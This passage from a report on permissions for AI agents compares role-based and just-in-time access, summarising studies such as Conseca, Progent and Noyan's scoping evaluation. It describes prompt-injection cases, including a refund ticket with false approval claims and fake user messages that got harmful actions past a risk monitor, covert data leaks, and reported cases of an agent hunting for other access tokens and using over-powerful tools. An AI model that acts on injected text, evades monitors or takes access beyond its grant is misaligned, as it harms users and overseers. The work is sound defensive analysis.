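An issuer can set the permissions before the task starts or revise them as the agent works. Two research systems, Conseca and Progent, illustrate these approaches. In both, a language model writes the policy and ordinary code checks every tool call against it, so an injected instruction can't influence the check itself.

Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), sets the policy once. Its policy model reads the user's request and a limited set of trusted information, such as the user's name, the current date and the list of folders, but not the emails or files that the agent opens during the task. If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, for example, the policy lets it send email only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It also forbids deleting emails.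 Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can check.

A system's developers choose what to trust, and they can easily trust too much. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can be long enough to contain a malicious instruction. Trusting too little also causes problems, because the policy model can't predict steps that depend on material it hasn't read. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the model has to write a policy without seeing the request.

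*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can change an agent's policy during a task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes adding permission to read emails and post on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting the messages to that name.

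A separate program then compares the old and new policies. If every tool call the new policy allows was already allowed by the old one, the change is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. If the new policy allows even one call that the old one blocked, the change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether any tool call could satisfy one set of conditions and fail another. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same, which Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement".

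In one example, an email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the policy model follows the instruction, it will propose adding permission to send email. The solver detects that this would expand the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse.

But the legitimate request to post on Slack also came from an email and also required an expansion. The solver can prove that a policy has expanded, but not whether the expansion is justified. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the restrictions. The solver ensures that this can't happen without approval, so the protection depends heavily on the approver. Shi and colleagues let users refuse all expansions, accept all of them, set rules for particular tools or review each one. In most of their experiments,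 they use automatic acceptance as a worst case. Under that setting, the guarantee no longer limits what a misled policy model can add.

For the shop, a fixed policy would suit a simple refund because the steps are predictable. Revising the policy helps more with a complaint that turns out to involve a missing parcel, a wrong address and the courier company, because each new fact may require another permission. However, each added permission is another decision that someone could get wrong.

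Conseca and Progent filter tool calls but don't create credentials, so the email password behind the filter may still open the whole mailbox. Shi and colleagues note that when Progent runs as a proxy between the agent and outside tools, it can't protect built-in tools that bypass the proxy. *Empirical Evaluation* argues for withholding the credential, since an agent can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist. The safest arrangement would use both a filter to check the details of each call and a narrow token to limit what a call can do if it bypasses the filter.

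### When the task text is poisoned

An issuer that uses a language model to read the task is vulnerable to prompt injection too. Fleming and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could word its task so that the model grants it too much access, and they leave defences to future work.

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp adds that her complaint also covers orders 4102, 4230 and 4391, and that the manager has approved all the refunds. If the shop passes her message to the issuer as the task, the issuer may grant permission for four refunds. The payment system then receives a valid, short-lived token for those four orders and pays the refunds. Every check after the issuer's decision works correctly, and the log shows four refunds within the task's limits.

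Conseca and Progent both assume that the user's request is honest. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user has little reason to attack herself, but a support agent takes requests from anyone who can place an order. In their own test of Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems to an employee's address. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user's request itself told the agent to follow instructions in emails. Answering support tickets is quite similar to that task, since it also involves acting on requests in messages.

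Hiding the ticket from the issuer isn't enough if the agent summarises the ticket in its request. The agent may believe the claim about the manager and ask for "four approved refunds", and the issuer then sees no trace of an attack.

The issuer could also check whether each action serves the task. Zhou and Zhang describe such a system, Task Shield, but they treat its check as a test of relevance that does not itself grant authority. All four refunds are relevant to the complaint as the customer wrote it.

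The issuer would be safer getting its facts from places where the customer can't write. Her login identifies her account, and the order database shows which orders are hers and what she paid. The complaint form can record the order number from the page where she opened it. The language model would then only pick a task type from a short list, such as "refund" or "missing parcel", and fixed rules would fill in the rest. A hostile ticket could still cause the model to pick the wrong task type, but it couldn't add somebody else's order. The customer can still lie about the lamp, but an employee reading the complaint would have the same problem.

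### When a permission goes stale

A permission that was correct when the issuer granted it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the issuer confirms at 10:00 that nobody has refunded order 4417, and gives the agent a ten-minute token. At 10:02, the customer phones and an employee refunds the order. At 10:04, the agent uses its still-valid token to refund the order again.

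Long-lived tokens make this worse. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes an agent that asks to delete a production database using a scope its user granted three hours earlier. Under the Model Context Protocol, the request goes ahead. Step-up authorization doesn't help, because it deals with missing scopes and the agent already has this one. The server has no standard way to check whether a person is still present and still wants the deletion.

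Revoking an older token may not help either. A token issued through an exchange isn't closely linked to the original. Jones and colleagues don't require that revoking the original also revoke the new one, so the result depends on the system. If the shop withdraws the agent's main access at noon, a token issued at 11:55 may keep working until it expires.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the gap but can't close it. The payment system can prevent the double refund by checking the order's status when it pays, even if the token allows the refund. Under the protocol's security guidance, servers shouldn't rely on a token's scopes without doing their own checks. A single-use token would stop the agent from repeating its own refund, but not from repeating the employee's. Zhou and Zhang also describe systems in which a change in permissions triggers a new check, which would help when the shop withdraws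 access during a task.

### How long the refund right stays open

Suppose the support agent works an eight-hour day and issues ten refunds. If its role lets it issue refunds, it can do so for all 480 minutes. If each refund instead gets its own two-minute permission, and no two overlap, the agent can issue refunds for a total of 20 minutes, 1/24 as long.

Just-in-time access makes less difference when the agent is busy. With 60 refunds a day, the right would be open for 120 minutes, still a quarter of the time it is open under the role. With 240, it could be open all day.

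The figure of 24 is most relevant to attacks whose timing is unrelated to the refunds. Someone who takes control of the agent's host at a random moment has a 1 in 24 chance of finding a refund permission open. The chance is the same for a hostile message in a ticket about opening hours, if the agent uses one token for all its tickets.

A hostile message in a refund request is different, because the request itself leads the issuer to open the permission. Let *q* be the chance that a hostile ticket gets the issuer to do this. If the ticket doesn't succeed, there is still a 1 in 24 chance that another customer's refund has left the permission open. The chance that the agent can issue a refund while it handles the hostile ticket is therefore:

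*q* + (1 − *q*) ÷ 24

This is about 4% if *q* is 0, 52% if *q* is one half, and 100% if *q* is 1, the same as under a role. An attacker who wants a refund will write a ticket that asks for one, so *q* will often be high. Shortening the permission from two minutes to ten seconds would hardly help, since the agent needs only a moment to make the call.

The permission's scope still limits the loss. If the hostile ticket opens a permission to refund any order, the attacker can get all four refunds within the two minutes, but she can get no more than the price of her own lamp if the permission covers only order 4417, up to £30.

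## How much risk does task-scoped access remove, and at what cost?

The refund sums above assume that the issuer can tell which permissions a task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (September 2026), by independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, measures how often a trained model identifies those permissions correctly. The paper uses an invented company to compare permissions fitted to each task with permissions fitted to a whole department.

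### Thirty-one points of exposure

The company comes from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), which released 600 short task descriptions for six departments, including Finance, Security and Customer Success. A language model wrote the tasks and labelled each one with the fewest permissions it requires, from a list of 15. An independent expert then labelled tasks again and agreed almost perfectly with the model (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

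Each permission has a risk weight. Four permissions, including reading the database, count 3 points each, eight count 2 and three count 1. An agent with all 15 has 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points of exposure.

Noyan's design has three layers, and a task gets a permission only if all three allow it. The role ceiling is a fixed list of permissions for each department. The classifier, a small language model, uses the task description to predict which permissions the task needs. The third layer is a few fixed bans that stop a task from having certain pairs of permissions. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

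| What each task gets | Points left, on average | Share of the 31 points removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling only | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

Adding the classifier to the role ceiling cuts exposure from 22.35 points to 4.85, a 78.3% reduction.

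The role ceiling removed only another 0.04 points on average once the classifier was in place, and all of that came from two tasks that lost a permission they needed. A ceiling could still help when an attacker misleads the classifier, but these tests included no attackers.

The 78.3% also depends on how broad the roles were. They covered whole departments and ranged from 16 points for Legal and Compliance to 26 each for Engineering and Security. The shop's support agent does one job with five permissions, so a classifier would have less to remove from its role.

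### Why "exposure removed" flatters a strict system

The measure counts every permission the system withholds as a gain, even if the task requires it, so an issuer that refused everything would score 100%.

The published figures give a rough upper limit on how much an issuer can remove without refusing permissions that tasks need. With the classifier alone, the average task had 4.89 points, of which 0.53 were over-grants and 4.36 were permissions the task needed. A perfect issuer would have to leave at least those 4.36 points, so it could remove at most about 86% of the 31 points. The measured 84.4% is already close to this limit, and a system that scored 90% on these tasks would be refusing permissions they need.

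Noyan also tested a stricter version of the bans, without exemptions for departments whose ordinary work requires a forbidden pair. This raised the exposure removed from 84.4% to 85.0%, but it also raised the share of tasks with an under-grant from 23% to 28%. The stricter bans took away seven permissions, six of which the classifier had been right to grant.

A task granted too little access either fails or has to ask for more. If the 23% rate held for the shop and its agent handled 200 tickets a day, about 46 of them would stall or go to an employee. The test covered only 100 tasks, so allowing for sampling error, the rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%.

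Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the system at a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should have an under-grant, and precision should be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks actually needed, averaged here over the 15 permissions. The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and the system grants it only above a threshold, which can be higher for riskier permissions. None of the six threshold settings met both conditions:

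- Noyan's recommended setting, with thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three levels of risk, had a precision of 0.915 but under-granted 21% of tasks.
- A flat threshold of 0.8 for everything raised precision to 0.941 and under-grants to 27%.
- The loosest setting still under-granted 16% of tasks, and its precision fell to 0.832.

A list of approved addresses helped more than any change of threshold. Using this list instead of the classifier to control external email brought precision to 0.940 and reduced under-grants to 18%. That is still well short of the standard, and the remaining under-grants were spread across so many permissions that no similar fix would remove most of them.

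Over-grants were more concentrated, with permission to read the database making up 34% of the unneeded points. Noyan attributes this more to the permission than to the classifier. "Read the database" covers both harmless and sensitive data, so even a perfect classifier has to grant access to both or neither. Splitting the permission by data sensitivity would probably help, just as "refund order 4417" is safer than "issue refunds".

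### A small classifier against Claude Haiku 4.5

The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Noyan trained it in about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, then compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model Anthropic released in October 2025. Haiku got no training for the job, only six worked examples and a description of the 15 permissions. Noyan tested both models at thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

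| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an over-grant | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks with an under-grant | 21% | 11% |
| Unneeded points per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| F1 | 0.881 | 0.886 |

F1 combines precision with recall, the share of needed permissions that the system grants. The two models' F1 scores differ by 0.005, which is too little to separate them on 100 tasks. But Haiku grants more unneeded permissions, which an attacker could use, while RoBERTa interrupts about twice as many tasks by withholding permissions they need.

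Noyan concludes that the model that decides permissions doesn't need to get stronger as the agents it supervises do, since its decision depends only on the task description and not on the agent's reasoning. This is plausible for simple tasks with honest descriptions. But the small model was trained on 500 tasks from the same six departments it was tested on, so it may partly have memorised what each department usually needs. Noyan acknowledges this and suggests leaving one department out of the training data. Until somebody does, a company can't assume that the model would work for a new team.

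A simpler reason to prefer the small model is that it can run on the company's own machines. Task descriptions then stay inside the company, and a supplier's updates won't change the model's behaviour.

### What the fixed bans added

Noyan's three bans target combinations of permissions that could leak data. One removes web requests from tasks that can read the database, another removes external email from tasks with database access, and the third removes web requests from tasks that can read uploaded files. The two database bans exempt departments whose written duties require the combination.

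Behind the RoBERTa classifier, the bans never took effect at any threshold, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair outside the exempt departments. Noyan argues that a backstop should be tested with the earlier layers switched off, which is reasonable, since that is when anyone would need it. The results without the classifier were not encouraging:

| Department | Role's points before and after the bans | Exposure removed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
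|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 → 23 | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Data and Analytics | 22 → 19 | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| Security | 26 → 23 | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22%) |

The bans changed nothing in the other three departments, whose roles contained no forbidden pair.

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 were harmless because they would never have used both permissions in the banned pair. Every department's role includes reading uploaded files, so an analyst's agent lost web access even when its task involved no files. Noyan therefore proposes applying the bans while the agent works and blocking it only when it tries to use the second permission. That should avoid nearly all of these failures, but Noyan hasn't tested it.

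Noyan also wrote the bans alone, from the same company policy that the language model had used to label the tasks, so it is not surprising that the bans caused no extra failures behind the classifier. Bans and labels may agree less at a real company, where the policy may be vaguer, out of date or ignored.

### Tests with real attacks and other tasks

All 600 tasks are legitimate requests. The evaluation measures how much an agent could misuse, and nobody tried to trick the classifier into granting more. Noyan expects the classifier to over-grant if someone poisons the task description.

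A fake user message can get harmful actions past an automated risk check. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a system from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A language model rates the risk of each action from 0 to 10, and any action that scores 3 or more has to wait for a person to review it. When METR's testers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score for a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 attempts scored low enough to go ahead without review.

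Progent checks each tool call against a policy. Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, two standard collections of attacks on agents, and report that it was effective on both. These tests count how often an attack succeeds, so their results can't be compared directly with Noyan's 84.4%. An agent with many unneeded permissions could still resist every attack in a benchmark, and one with very few could still fall to a serious attack.

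MiniScope also limits an agent to what its task requires, and it builds a hierarchy of permissions automatically so that nobody has to write the policy by hand. Zabolotnii accepts that checks like those in Progent and MiniScope give a real guarantee about each call, but points out that a permitted call may still rely on outdated information.

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 command-line tasks and had them state in advance which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute for each one. According to Zabolotnii's summary, leading models made the same two kinds of error that Noyan found, leaving out permissions the work required and granting others that were unused or sensitive. An administrator can't fix both by making a model stricter or more lenient, because reducing one kind of error increases the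 other, as happened with Noyan's thresholds.

Predicting what a user would allow is no easier. Wu and colleagues' predictor was right 85.1% of the time, but only 66.9% of the time for a user with no history of decisions. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for high-confidence predictions alone, but the user then has to make the remaining decisions. These figures measure agreement with the user's own choices, and Wu and colleagues found that people often allowed too much or too little.

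### Whether agents use permissions they don't need

Surplus permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran the 544-scenario test mentioned in the section on roles. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary and three have more power than the task needs. For example, to change an employee's manager, the agent can use the normal HR form or write directly to the employee database.

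The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call works. An agent counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. The six models with over-privilege rates above 30% included Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

These rates describe agents whose tools keep failing. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models and also tested three of them without failures. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without failures, compared with 70.4% when the ordinary tools failed.

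The repeat also shows that the individual figures aren't very stable. It included four of the six models that had been above 30%, and two of them dropped below that level. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9%, and DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 31.8% to 18.6%. Differences in tool order and in how the models were run may explain some of this.

However, the main measure misses much of the unnecessary use of powerful tools. It doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then switches to a powerful one, even though retrying would have worked. Kimi K2.5 was over-privileged in 18.0% of scenarios by the official definition, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

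Telling agents to use less powerful tools helps only partly. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its level of power and told the models to prefer the least powerful one. For Qwen3.5-397B, the official rate fell from 38.4% to 2.9%, but the model still ended up using a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues found that training one Qwen model to refuse harmful requests cut its harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

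An issuer that never grants the powerful tool avoids the problem, but the agent may not finish its task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools, and it completed only 19.9% of the repeated scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

Granting too few permissions could lead agents to seek more access too, since a missing permission also shows up as an error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, hit an authentication error and searched through configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

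### Asking a person

A system can send every doubtful request to a person, but people don't review routine prompts very carefully. Researchers often cite a figure from the same Anthropic article, published in March 2026, that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests to run commands or change files. The article doesn't give the number of users or prompts, or the period covered.

Users may have approved 93% of the requests because they were careless, or because they checked carefully and 93% were harmless. To measure carelessness, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

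Anthropic later ran such a test. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97% and describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93%.

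The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a real database. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was promoting an automatic classifier to replace the prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but in the March article it had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

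People can also pay attention when a decision seems worth the effort. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. The shop would probably get better decisions by asking an employee to approve one proposed resolution for a whole complaint than by asking them to approve each database query and email.

Too many prompts can also lead users to abandon just-in-time access. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users had effectively given their agent a standing role, probably a much broader one than an administrator would write.

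## Are roles enough when an agent keeps its internal state closed?

According to the first half of Cornejo's rule, roles can manage the external interactions of an agent that shares nothing with others. The argument is that the check happens outside the agent and doesn't depend on its reasoning, as in the refund example. The shop can therefore give the same role to an agent it built or to one from a supplier that won't explain how the agent works.

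A role check works equally well whether or not an agent publishes its reasoning, so keeping the reasoning closed neither strengthens nor weakens the check. Whether roles are enough depends on how much harm a closed agent can do with the actions its role permits, and on whether just-in-time access would work better for the same agent.

### Electronic institutions

Researchers who built multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs interact, faced this problem in the 2000s. Sierra explained in *Agent-Mediated Electronic Commerce* (2004) that the designers of an open system don't know in advance which agents will take part and can't assume that they will cooperate. He favoured defining the agents' roles and the possible interactions between them "without looking into their internals".

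One such approach is the electronic institution, which Sierra helped develop. *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* (Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu, 2010) describes outside agents, either people or programs, that join an institution to pursue their own goals. The institution has no access to their internal state. Each activity, such as an auction, is a "scene" with a diagram of its possible states and the messages that move it from one to the next. Every agent has a "governor", software that keeps a copy of the institution's current state and passes on each of the agent's messages only if the rules allow it at that point.

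Suppose the shop ran refunds this way, with the states "complaint open", "order confirmed", "refund proposed" and "refund paid". The governor would block a refund proposal until someone had confirmed the order. It would also block a second refund, because no message leads out of "refund paid". An ordinary role that includes "issue refunds" would allow both. The precedent therefore supports something stricter than standard role-based access, because what an agent could do depended on both its role and what had already happened.

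The institutions' agents were also easier to control because they communicated in formal messages. A £40 bid in an auction can carry little other information, whereas the shop's support agent writes ordinary emails. A governor could check that the agent replied to a customer at the right stage, but it couldn't detect that the reply contained another customer's address.

Strict roles could also stall a scene when no agent was there to play a required role, because the platform couldn't force an agent to act. Ceballos and colleagues wrote their paper to address this problem. They proposed a "dispatcher" that invites available agents into a stalled scene and creates new ones if necessary. The shop could do the same if every agent that can confirm orders is busy, but each new copy would also hold the role's permissions.

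Sierra didn't think roles and rules were enough for electronic commerce. He summed up its requirements as organisation, mechanism and trust. By mechanism he meant auctions and negotiation, and he treated ways of building trust between agents as a separate area of research.

### What "opaque" means in Agent2Agent

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes a similar assumption about the agents that use it. Under its principle of "opaque execution", agents can work together based on their declared capabilities and the information they exchange, without "needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

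This wording doesn't forbid sharing. Opacity means that the courier's agent can't demand to see the support agent's state, but it doesn't limit what the support agent volunteers. If the support agent puts its whole plan and a customer's history into a message, the protocol will deliver them. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presents the protocol as a way for agents to collaborate even when they don't share memory, tools and context, but one of the specification's goals is to let them "exchange context".

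An opaque agent reveals its public card, the state of each task and the results. It may also reveal a task's message history if the other side asks for it. Ghumare notes that an agent choosing where to send work will read the skills listed on the card. The opaque agent receives messages that can contain text, files and structured data.

### Hostile text still gets in

The most obvious objection to relying on roles is that an agent with closed internal state still takes input from outside. The support agent has to read customers' complaints and the courier's replies, and either can contain an injected instruction. The notice included with *a2a samples*, a collection of example code for the protocol, tells developers to treat any agent outside their direct control as a "potentially untrusted entity".

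Whatever an agent reads, its role prevents only the damage that would require access outside the role. The support role therefore protects payroll but not refunds, which are part of the role.

The shop can do more by narrowing the inputs. For example, it could accept only a date and one of four statuses from the courier's agent, such as "delivered" or "lost", and have ordinary code discard everything else. The code would then discard any injected instruction, although the courier's agent could still report a false status. Such restricted inputs are close to the formal messages of an electronic institution. This restriction won't work for complaints, because customers need to explain in their own words what went wrong.

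### Permitted messages can carry secrets

An agent with closed internal state can still leak data through its outputs. Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), where a customer lets a service program process private data and wants to be sure that the program won't pass it on. Blocking the program's access to other files isn't enough. For instance, the program may have to send its owner a bill, and it can encode the data there. Lampson also described "covert" channels, which nobody intended for communication. A program can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can read a message from the changes.

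The support agent's emails are like the bill, because it can't do its job without sending them. In the earlier lethal trifecta example, nobody had to inspect the agent's internal state, because it emailed the ten addresses itself.

Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what the program puts into channels like the bill. The shop could similarly limit the support agent to sending the courier's agent one of four fixed instructions, such as "redeliver" or "return to sender". Each instruction would then convey at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A ten-digit phone number has 10¹⁰ possible values, or about 33 bits. A hijacked support agent would therefore need at least 17 instructions to pass one number to an accomplice, whereas a single free-text message could contain hundreds of phone numbers.

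A role can include this restriction if the permission is "send one of these four instructions" instead of "message the courier". The restriction slows a leak but doesn't stop it, and the timing of the instructions could carry extra information. However, 17 strange instructions about one parcel would be much easier to spot in a log than a phone number hidden in a long message.

A just-in-time permission to send email has the same weakness, since an agent can easily send a secret within ten minutes. Just-in-time access helps earlier, by limiting what the agent can read. If the issuer lets the agent read only the current customer's record, and the agent's context contains no other customer's record, a hijacked agent can't leak the other customers' addresses. With the standing support role, it can look them up at any time.

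### State that isn't as closed as it seems

Suppose the support agent keeps a private memory to learn from past complaints. On Monday, a customer tells it her new address. On Tuesday, another customer asks about a parcel for the same street, and the agent retrieves her address and mentions it. The agent's state is closed by this report's definition, because no other agent has read the memory, but one customer has still received another's information. Lampson also included the case of a service program that keeps memory, which can collect a customer's data, wait for its owner to call it, and then hand the data over.

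Separation between agents can also fail. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had messaged one another during a test.

The best reply is that engineers can enforce closure and test it. The shop could start every ticket with an empty context and store each customer's notes under her account. If the memory store checks which customer has logged in, the agent can't retrieve the address from Monday's ticket while handling Tuesday's, whatever the second customer writes. But the agent would also lose useful knowledge, such as that a particular lamp often arrives broken, unless the shop kept general lessons in a separate store without personal details.

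The shop can't run these tests on the courier's agent. Agent2Agent requires an agent to list only the tasks that the requesting client is allowed to see, but this rule covers task records, not the agent's private memory. Because the agent is opaque, the shop can't check whether it keeps what it learns from different retailers separate. The shop has to rely on the courier's word or on a contract that lets somebody inspect the system.

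### What an issuer loses when it can't see the agent's reasons

Closed internal state may harm just-in-time access more than roles, because an issuer has to establish what the task is, while a role-based check doesn't depend on the agent's purpose. If the issuer can't inspect the agent's context or plan, it may have only the purpose that the agent declares. The support agent might ask to read a customer's record "to resolve a complaint about damaged goods", and a hijacked agent could send exactly the same request. As with a poisoned task description, the issuer would be basing its decision on text that an attacker may have influenced.

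*SoK*, a survey of research on agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), calls the underlying problem a mismatch between trust and authorization. A system checks an agent's identity and gives it a fixed set of permissions. If the agent then reads an untrustworthy web page or makes a mistake, it deserves less trust, but its permissions stay the same. For example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to find password reset links, and the permission check allows both.

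Their solution is "belief-aware" access control, in which the permissions depend on how much the agent's current information and plan deserve to be trusted. They express this as a ratio:

safety margin = (*T*<sub>B</sub> × *T*<sub>I</sub>) ÷ *R*<sub>P</sub>

*T*<sub>B</sub> is trust in the agent's beliefs, based on where the information came from, how confident the model is, and whether it reaches the same conclusion when it repeats its reasoning. *T*<sub>I</sub> is trust in the intended action, based on the tool and what the tool is likely to return. *R*<sub>P</sub> is the highest of three risks: exposing private data, doing something irreversible, and causing damage that spreads. The system permits the action if the ratio is above an upper threshold, refuses it if the ratio is below a lower one, and asks a person if the ratio falls between them.

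In one example from Shi, Du and colleagues, hidden text in a web advertisement tells an agent on a phone to transfer money. The text comes from an unverified page, so *T*<sub>B</sub> is only 0.09. With *T*<sub>I</sub> at 0.3 and *R*<sub>P</sub> at 1, the safety margin is 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5, and the system stops to warn the user. But if trust scores can't exceed 1, no transfer with a risk of 1 could reach 1.5, even one the user had requested. The researchers chose the scores themselves, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it can separate good requests from bad ones.

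Shi, Du and colleagues also offer a proof that fixed permissions fail. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and deletes the system's files only if that program stops. No method can predict for every such agent whether it will attempt the deletion, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in the 1930s.

This is a good argument against certifying an agent as safe in advance, but a role doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will do. If the agent's role doesn't include deleting files, the system can refuse whenever the agent tries to delete one. The email example is a much stronger argument against roles, because an agent that summarises email needs the permission that an attacker would misuse.

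Closed internal state would damage belief-aware control more when another party owns the agent. The issuer can estimate the risk of an action from the request alone, but to judge the agent's beliefs, it needs a record of what the agent has read, the probabilities behind the model's output, and perhaps several runs of the same reasoning. The shop could collect all this from its own support agent, since an agent can be closed to other agents and still open to its owner. The courier's agent would give the shop only the figures that the courier chose to report. Shi, Du and colleagues recognise that an attacker might fake high confidence, but leave the problem to future research.

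### Checking a declared purpose

An issuer can also check an agent's stated reason against facts the issuer can observe, even if the agent's state is closed. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes this for agents that manage cloud computers. The agent has no credential that can change anything. It submits a proposed action with a justification, and a separate system checks the action against fixed rules and the justification against live data. If the agent asks to shut down a server because of "high CPU utilization" but the server is running at 15% of capacity, the system refuses. If both checks succeed, the system creates a credential that expires when the action is complete.

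He and Yu tested their prototype on 10,000 requests for simulated cloud operations, 2,500 of which were unsafe. The fixed rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe requests, or 93%. The other 175 passed the rules but gave reasons that contradicted the monitoring data, and the second check blocked all of them. The checks added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds, which a customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice.

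He and Yu's perfect score is weak evidence because they designed the test for their own system. In that test, every unsafe request that got past the rules had a justification that the data could disprove. A harmful action with a true justification would be harder to catch. For example, a server may be at 95% capacity because thousands of customers are using it, and an agent that cites this figure as a reason to shut it down would pass the consistency check.

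For the broken lamp, the shop can confirm from its records that order 4417 exists, that it cost £30, that the courier delivered it and that nobody has refunded it, but not that the lamp is broken. If the customer had said that the parcel never arrived, the courier's delivery record would be some evidence for or against the claim. In both cases, the issuer can verify part of the declared purpose, and an employee or a fixed rule has to decide whether that part is enough.

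An open agent would not fully solve this problem, even though the issuer could read its reasoning. Shi, Du and colleagues suggest auditing an agent's reasoning before it acts, but admit that no standard tools do this reliably. The reasoning may also leave out what actually influenced the decision. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) that reading models' reasoning worked better than watching their actions alone, but that most models were still not perfectly monitorable. An agent that believes a customer's false claim may also repeat it in its reasoning, whereas the shop could check the claim against its own records.

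Just-in-time access can work well with a closed agent when the issuer can independently check the purpose of a request. Suppose a courier's agent asks for a customer's phone number to arrange a redelivery. A standing courier role might show the agent the phone number for every parcel the courier carries. An issuer could instead release only that customer's number, after confirming that the customer had asked the shop for a redelivery.

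If the courier's agent instead requests a customer's purchase history "to improve routing", the shop has no record that could confirm this purpose. An issuer that accepts any plausible explanation might grant the request, but a courier role without access to purchase histories would block it.

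## Can just-in-time access protect information once an agent shares it?

Under the second half of Cornejo's rule, agents that share their internal state should get just-in-time access. The main difficulty is that a permission controls access to a resource, and information can leave the resource. When the issuer withdraws permission to read a customer's record, the agent can't open the record again. But its context still contains what it read, and other agents can read whatever it has written elsewhere.

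### A summary that outlives the permission

Suppose the shop has opened its shared notes to the courier company's agent, which has no right to read customer records. A customer with a broken lamp asks for a replacement. At 10:00, the issuer lets the support agent read her record for two minutes. At 10:01, the support agent writes in the notes that the lamp arrived broken and that she has had three refunds this year. Its permission expires at 10:02. At 11:00, the courier's agent opens the notes to arrange the delivery and reads the summary. If the customer later reports a missing parcel, the courier's agent may treat her report as suspect because of refunds it had no right to see.

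The issuer and the expiry time both worked correctly. A different check could have helped at each step:

| Time | What happens | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
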